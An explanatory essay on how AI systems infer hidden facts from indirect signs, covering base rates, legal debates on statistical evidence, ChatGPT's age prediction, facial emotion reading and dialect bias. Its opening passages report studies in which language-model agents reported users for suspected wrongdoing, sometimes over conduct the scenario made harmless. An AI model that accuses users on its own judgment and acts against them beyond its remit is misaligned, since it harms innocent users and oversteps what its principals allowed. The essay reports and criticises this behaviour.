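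In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested agents in various staged scenarios under different conditions. Rates of reporting differed widely between model families. Agents reported substantially more often when the system prompt encouraged them to act morally. They reported less often when given a more complicated task, or when given more tools and a detailed workflow. None of these changes makes a suspected fraud more or less likely to be real, so an agent whose decision to report depends so much on its workload is not a reliable judge of when to report.

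Anthropic found a more direct sign of poor judgment in 2025 while testing Petri, a tool in which one model tests another by staging scenarios. Models sometimes tried to report conduct that the scenario explicitly made harmless, such as a company dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. They seem to have reacted to the scenario's resemblance to a cover-up story without checking whether anyone would be hurt.

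In most of these tests, the researchers wrote the wrongdoing to be real, so a model that reported it was at least right about the facts. The invoice case is harder because an innocent explanation may exist somewhere the agent hasn't looked. An experiment could use pairs of companies with identical suspicious payments, where only one company in each pair has a board approval on file, and record whether agents look for the approval before accusing anyone. The models in these studies are all from 2025 or earlier, and both the Petri scenarios and the original Opus 4 tests gave them unusual freedom to act, so the results don't show how often a current agent would report an ordinary user.

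## Inferring hidden facts from indirect signs

An agent that can't ask who owns the files in a shared folder can still look for clues. If the file names match the user's other work, the files are probably the user's. The names are a proxy for ownership. Similarly, a robot can infer from an unbroken vase that the vase's owner cares about it. Proxies can be good evidence, but how much they prove depends on how common the hidden fact is. Even strong evidence of this kind may not justify acting against someone.

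### What a 99% accurate detector finds

Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector is right 99% of the time on both kinds.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 flagged requests are malicious, or about 1%. The detector makes few mistakes per harmless request, but there are so many harmless requests that the mistakes swamp the real finds. The share of malicious requests before anyone runs the detector is the *base rate*. Bayes' rule combines it with the flag:

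odds after the flag = odds before × P(flag | malicious) / P(flag | harmless)

Here the odds that a flagged sender is malicious are 1/9,999 × 99, or 1 to 101. The flag makes malice about 98 times more likely, but the sender is still almost certainly innocent. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 harmless requests.

A second, equally accurate detector run only on the flagged requests would leave about 98 malicious and 100 harmless ones flagged. This holds only if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but detectors that use the same text often misclassify the same messages.

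A detector's scores are *calibrated* if they match the actual frequencies, so that 70% of the requests it scores at 70% are malicious. A calibrated detector can still be useless. One that gave every request a score of 0.01% would be perfectly calibrated here but wouldn't identify any malicious senders. Calibration can also fail when a detector moves to a new setting. If developers test this one on a set in which half the requests are malicious, 99% of its flags will be correct. Applying that figure to the million requests would overstate the chance that a flagged sender is malicious by a factor of about 100.

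### The spectator without a ticket

A flag that is right 1% of the time can't justify punishing anyone. Philosophers and lawyers have debated cases where the probability is much higher. *Statistical evidence and individual litigants* describes a football match that sells 100 tickets but draws 1,000 spectators, so nine in ten got in without paying. A spectator called Hatter is sued on these numbers alone. Civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not, and this one is 90% likely. Still, it seems wrong to find Hatter liable, even though it seems right to find another fan liable on more ordinary evidence with the same one-in-ten chance of a mistake.

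Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, discusses a Mrs. Smith, who breaks both legs when she swerves to avoid a weaving taxi. The town has two cab companies, Red Cab and Green Cab. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, 60% of the cabs are red, which makes it more likely than not that Red Cab was at fault. Thomson suggests that a court needs *individualized* evidence, which has a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did. Witness testimony can have this connection, since a witness says "red" because a red cab went past her. The size of Red Cab's fleet has no such connection to the accident.

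Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, instead ask whether the evidence would have been different if the claim had been false. They compare a witness who is 70% reliable at recognizing a company's buses with a statistic about the company's share of local buses. The witness's evidence is *sensitive* to the truth because the witness would probably have said so if a different company's bus had caused the harm. The statistic isn't sensitive, because it would have been the same.

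It is less clear why a court should care about sensitivity if the risk of error is the same. One answer from Enoch and colleagues concerns incentives. If a court made every spectator at Hatter's match pay, buying a ticket would not protect anyone from liability, so people would have less reason to buy one. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, they stress that their explanation of people's intuitions did not by itself justify those intuitions.

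Both accounts have critics. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law* (2015) offers counterexamples and argues that both accounts imply a court can't convict an innocent person without being at fault. If the defendant's guilt must cause proper evidence, there can be no proper evidence against an innocent person, so a court that convicted one must have broken the rules. That seems too strong, because a careful court can still convict an innocent person through bad luck. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that courts already accept statistics in some cases, such as claims that a chemical made someone ill.

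*Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* (Krauss, 2022) argues that statistics can be enough for liability or even a conviction. This view is appealing because it can mean fewer wrong verdicts. If the organizers sued all 1,000 spectators, finding everyone liable would produce 100 wrong verdicts, while finding nobody liable would produce 900. Anyone who rejects the statistics has to explain why the extra 800 errors are worth accepting.

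Both sides could partly agree on the incentive argument, because it depends on whether people can affect the evidence against them. The same question helps sort the proxies that AI systems use. A message asking how to avoid leaving traces in a victim's network reflects what its sender wants, and a different sender would probably have written something else. A higher risk score for everyone who writes from a certain country is like the head count at Hatter's match, because an honest user there can do nothing to lower it.

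### Whether moral stakes change what to believe

In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at a club in Washington where most of the Black people present were staff. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Many people think she wronged him even if the statistics made it likely that he was an attendant, and some think the belief itself wronged him.

According to *moral encroachment*, the moral stakes of a belief can raise the amount of evidence it needs. Rima Basu argues that beliefs can wrong people, so a belief that demeans someone because of race needs more support than a harmless one. In her 2018 paper *Moral Encroachment*, Sarah Moss applies the idea to probabilities as well. On her view, weakening "he is an attendant" to "he is probably an attendant" doesn't necessarily remove the need for more evidence.

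The main objection is that the moral cost of a mistake isn't evidence about whether something is true. Someone who lowers an estimate because it is unpleasant will make worse predictions, including about people who need protection. The critic can say that the woman should have kept her estimate and asked a question before giving an order.

For software, the critic's approach seems better. A detector that shifted its scores according to the stakes would no longer be calibrated, so nobody could tell what its scores meant. Its developers can instead keep the scores calibrated and require a higher score before the system does anything harmful. But Basu's concern still applies to what a system records, because a label such as "likely fraudster" can pass to other systems that treat it as established.

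### How ChatGPT estimates age

Age estimation is probably the most widely used inference of this kind in chatbots. A user's age can determine whether a sexual role-play or a diet plan is acceptable, but anyone can type a false birth date.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced an age prediction system for ChatGPT. The system uses the age a user states, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in November 2026, adds the general topics a user talks about. ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) reports that Instagram considers similar signs, such as birthday posts, users' friends and whether someone is offline during school hours.

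If ChatGPT's system estimates that a user is under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August. The account stays active, but this version limits content such as graphic violence, romantic role-play and extreme dieting advice. OpenAI says the system defaults to the safer experience when its estimate is uncertain or its information is incomplete.

The estimate can change, so an adult may find their account moved to the teen version. OpenAI then sends an email and a prompt to verify. Depending on the country, the adult can give a live selfie, a government ID or both to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that user's age. Verification isn't available to every account, but an adult moved to the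 teen version by a new prediction can use it at any time.

Adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for minors can correct the error by proving their age, but they give up some privacy to do so. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were frustrated at having to do this. The opposite error is harder to find, because a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult has little reason to report it.

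### Published error rates

OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rates, saying only that the prediction "is not perfect." In March 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. That rate may be out of date. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* noted in August that outsiders still didn't know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who give a false age.

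The 12% miss rate for minors also means little without the error rate for adults, since a system that classified everyone as a minor would miss none. Suppose adults outnumber minors nine to one and the system mistakes 5% of adults for minors. Among 1,000 users, it would correctly restrict 88 minors and wrongly restrict 45 adults.

Persona reports that its selfie check misjudged the ages of 13- to 17-year-olds by an average of 1.77 years in a test on about 200,000 images. In an Australian trial, the average error was 1.39 years for people with the lightest skin and 1.95 years for those with the darkest, though the second group had only 206 samples. The system also estimated that one Indigenous 15-year-old was 62.

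A company can allow for such errors by requiring people to look well over the limit. When Persona set the threshold at 25, no one under 18 passed, but only about 2% of people aged 18 to 20 did. Nearly all people in that age group would therefore need another way to prove their age.

Voice is so far a less reliable guide to age. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested several audio models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, on recordings of children under 13. Depending on the model and the clips, 2.5% to 42.5% of answers put the child over 13. In one set of tests, a Gemini model was asked about each child 27 times. Only 6.1% of its answers were wrong, but it misjudged 68% of the children at least once, so a child who can keep retrying an age check will often pass it.

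How refusals were counted mattered even more. An OpenAI model was wrong in 42.5% of its answers about six-second clips, but it often declined to answer. Counting each refusal as "child" lowers the error rate to 14.7%, and counting each as "adult" raises it to 80.1%.

A model could give a confident explanation without having heard anything. When a software fault turned some recordings into unreadable text, the Gemini model still described children aged 5 to 10 as having the resonant voices of mature adults.

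Text can also reveal age. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for clues in a conversation, such as exam schedules, and checks that each one concerns the speaker and not, say, the speaker's child. On synthetic Chinese dialogues, it found 90% of the minors, and 94% of the people it flagged were minors. But half the speakers in the test were minors. If only 5% had been, fewer than half of the people the system flagged would have been minors. The researchers advise against using its output alone for high-stakes automated actions, and want people to be able to appeal.

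### Reading willingness from faces

A care robot that relies on a patient's face may misjudge whether she minds being touched. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found only a weak link between facial expressions and feelings. People often don't scowl when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating.

Suppose a robot washes a patient 1,000 times, and she is unwilling in 50 of them. She frowns in 30% of the washes she doesn't want, and in 10% of the others because the water is cold or her shoulder hurts. The robot would see 110 frowns, of which only 15 meant she was unwilling, and it would see no frown in 35 of the 50 washes she didn't want.

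Nelson and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o and a Gemini model matched or exceeded people at labeling facial emotions in a standard set of photographs, although the models often misread fear. Actors posed for the photographs, so the test measures whether a model recognizes the expression an actor was trying to make, which is much easier than telling how a patient feels. Even a correct label wouldn't show whether a patient is willing, because someone can be afraid of an injection and still consent to it.

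Performance also varies with who is being observed. In a 2019 study, Taati and colleagues found that software for locating facial features was less accurate on older people with dementia than on healthy people of similar age. Parkinson's disease can leave a face almost still, and autistic people on average show fewer of the expressions that others expect. In a 2002 meta-analysis, Elfenbein and Ambady found that people were about 9 percentage points more accurate at recognizing emotions in members of their own national or ethnic group. A system trained mostly on one group's faces and judgments may likewise be less accurate on other groups.

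These studies are mostly old, and newer systems may do better. A useful test would compare a system's reading with what patients later said they had wanted, and include patients whose faces are hard to read. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

### When dialect changes the verdict

Some signs affect a system's judgment even though they have no bearing on the hidden fact. This is the reverse of observationally equivalent situations, because the inputs differ but the morally decisive facts are the same.

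In a 2019 study of hate speech detection, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. The human labels used to train such classifiers were part of the problem. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers drew their attention to its dialect. Some of the errors with reclaimed slurs may have a similar cause.

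Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models statements from imaginary murder defendants, written in either African American English or standard American English. The models chose a death sentence for 27.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of those who used standard American English, though the dialect was no evidence of what any defendant had done. Those models are old, but Bui and colleagues (2025) found a similar bias in German. Every model they tested associated dialect speakers with more negative traits and carried this over into decisions. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it a sample of the dialect.

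That last result suggests that telling a system more about the speaker may not fix these errors. Information about a group can help a model interpret a phrase, but it can also introduce a stereotype. Developers can check for this by sending the same request in several dialects. If the verdict changes, the system is responding to the dialect of the request rather than its meaning.

### Once people know the sign

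A proxy works because people tend to behave differently depending on whether the hidden fact is true of them. Suppose 80% of adults and 20% of teenagers mention a job to a chatbot. An adult is then four times as likely as a teenager to mention one. If teenagers learn that this unlocks the adult version and 70% of them start mentioning jobs, an adult is only 1.14 times as likely to do so, and a mention is almost no evidence of age. Similarly, the word "me" in a request to edit a photograph would become weaker evidence that the user is the person pictured if people learned that it unlocked edits. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

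Some signs are easier to fake than others. A teenager can invent a birth date in a second, but faking months of adult behavior on an account takes effort. A live selfie check requires an older face, though an older brother may be willing to take the selfie.

Keeping the signs secret slows down people trying to fake them, but it also prevents honest people from finding out why a system misjudged them. A system that allows unlimited retries will gradually reveal its signs anyway. A safer approach is to assume that any published or guessable sign will become less reliable, and to keep measuring its error rate against cases where the truth is known.

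### When to ask instead of acting

An inference can justify one act but be far too weak to justify another. In the robot example, the chance that a frowning patient is unwilling is only 14%. That is plenty of reason for the robot to pause and ask her, because pausing takes a few seconds and carrying on could wrong her, but it would be a poor reason to record that she refuses care.

The flagged requests are similar, and each has about a 1% chance of being malicious. Closing all 10,098 accounts would punish 9,999 harmless users to stop 99 malicious ones. The model could instead give a safer answer or ask for evidence that an attacker would struggle to fake.

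Asking a question also lets people supply evidence about themselves. Hatter may still have his ticket, and an adult in the teen version can show an ID. Someone who has thrown the ticket away or has no ID needs another way to respond. Otherwise, the system's uncertainty burdens the people least able to bear it.

An indirect sign of whether someone consents can justify stopping more easily than starting. If a patient smiles as a robot approaches, she may like the robot, or she may be greeting the nurse behind it. The robot should still ask before it touches her.
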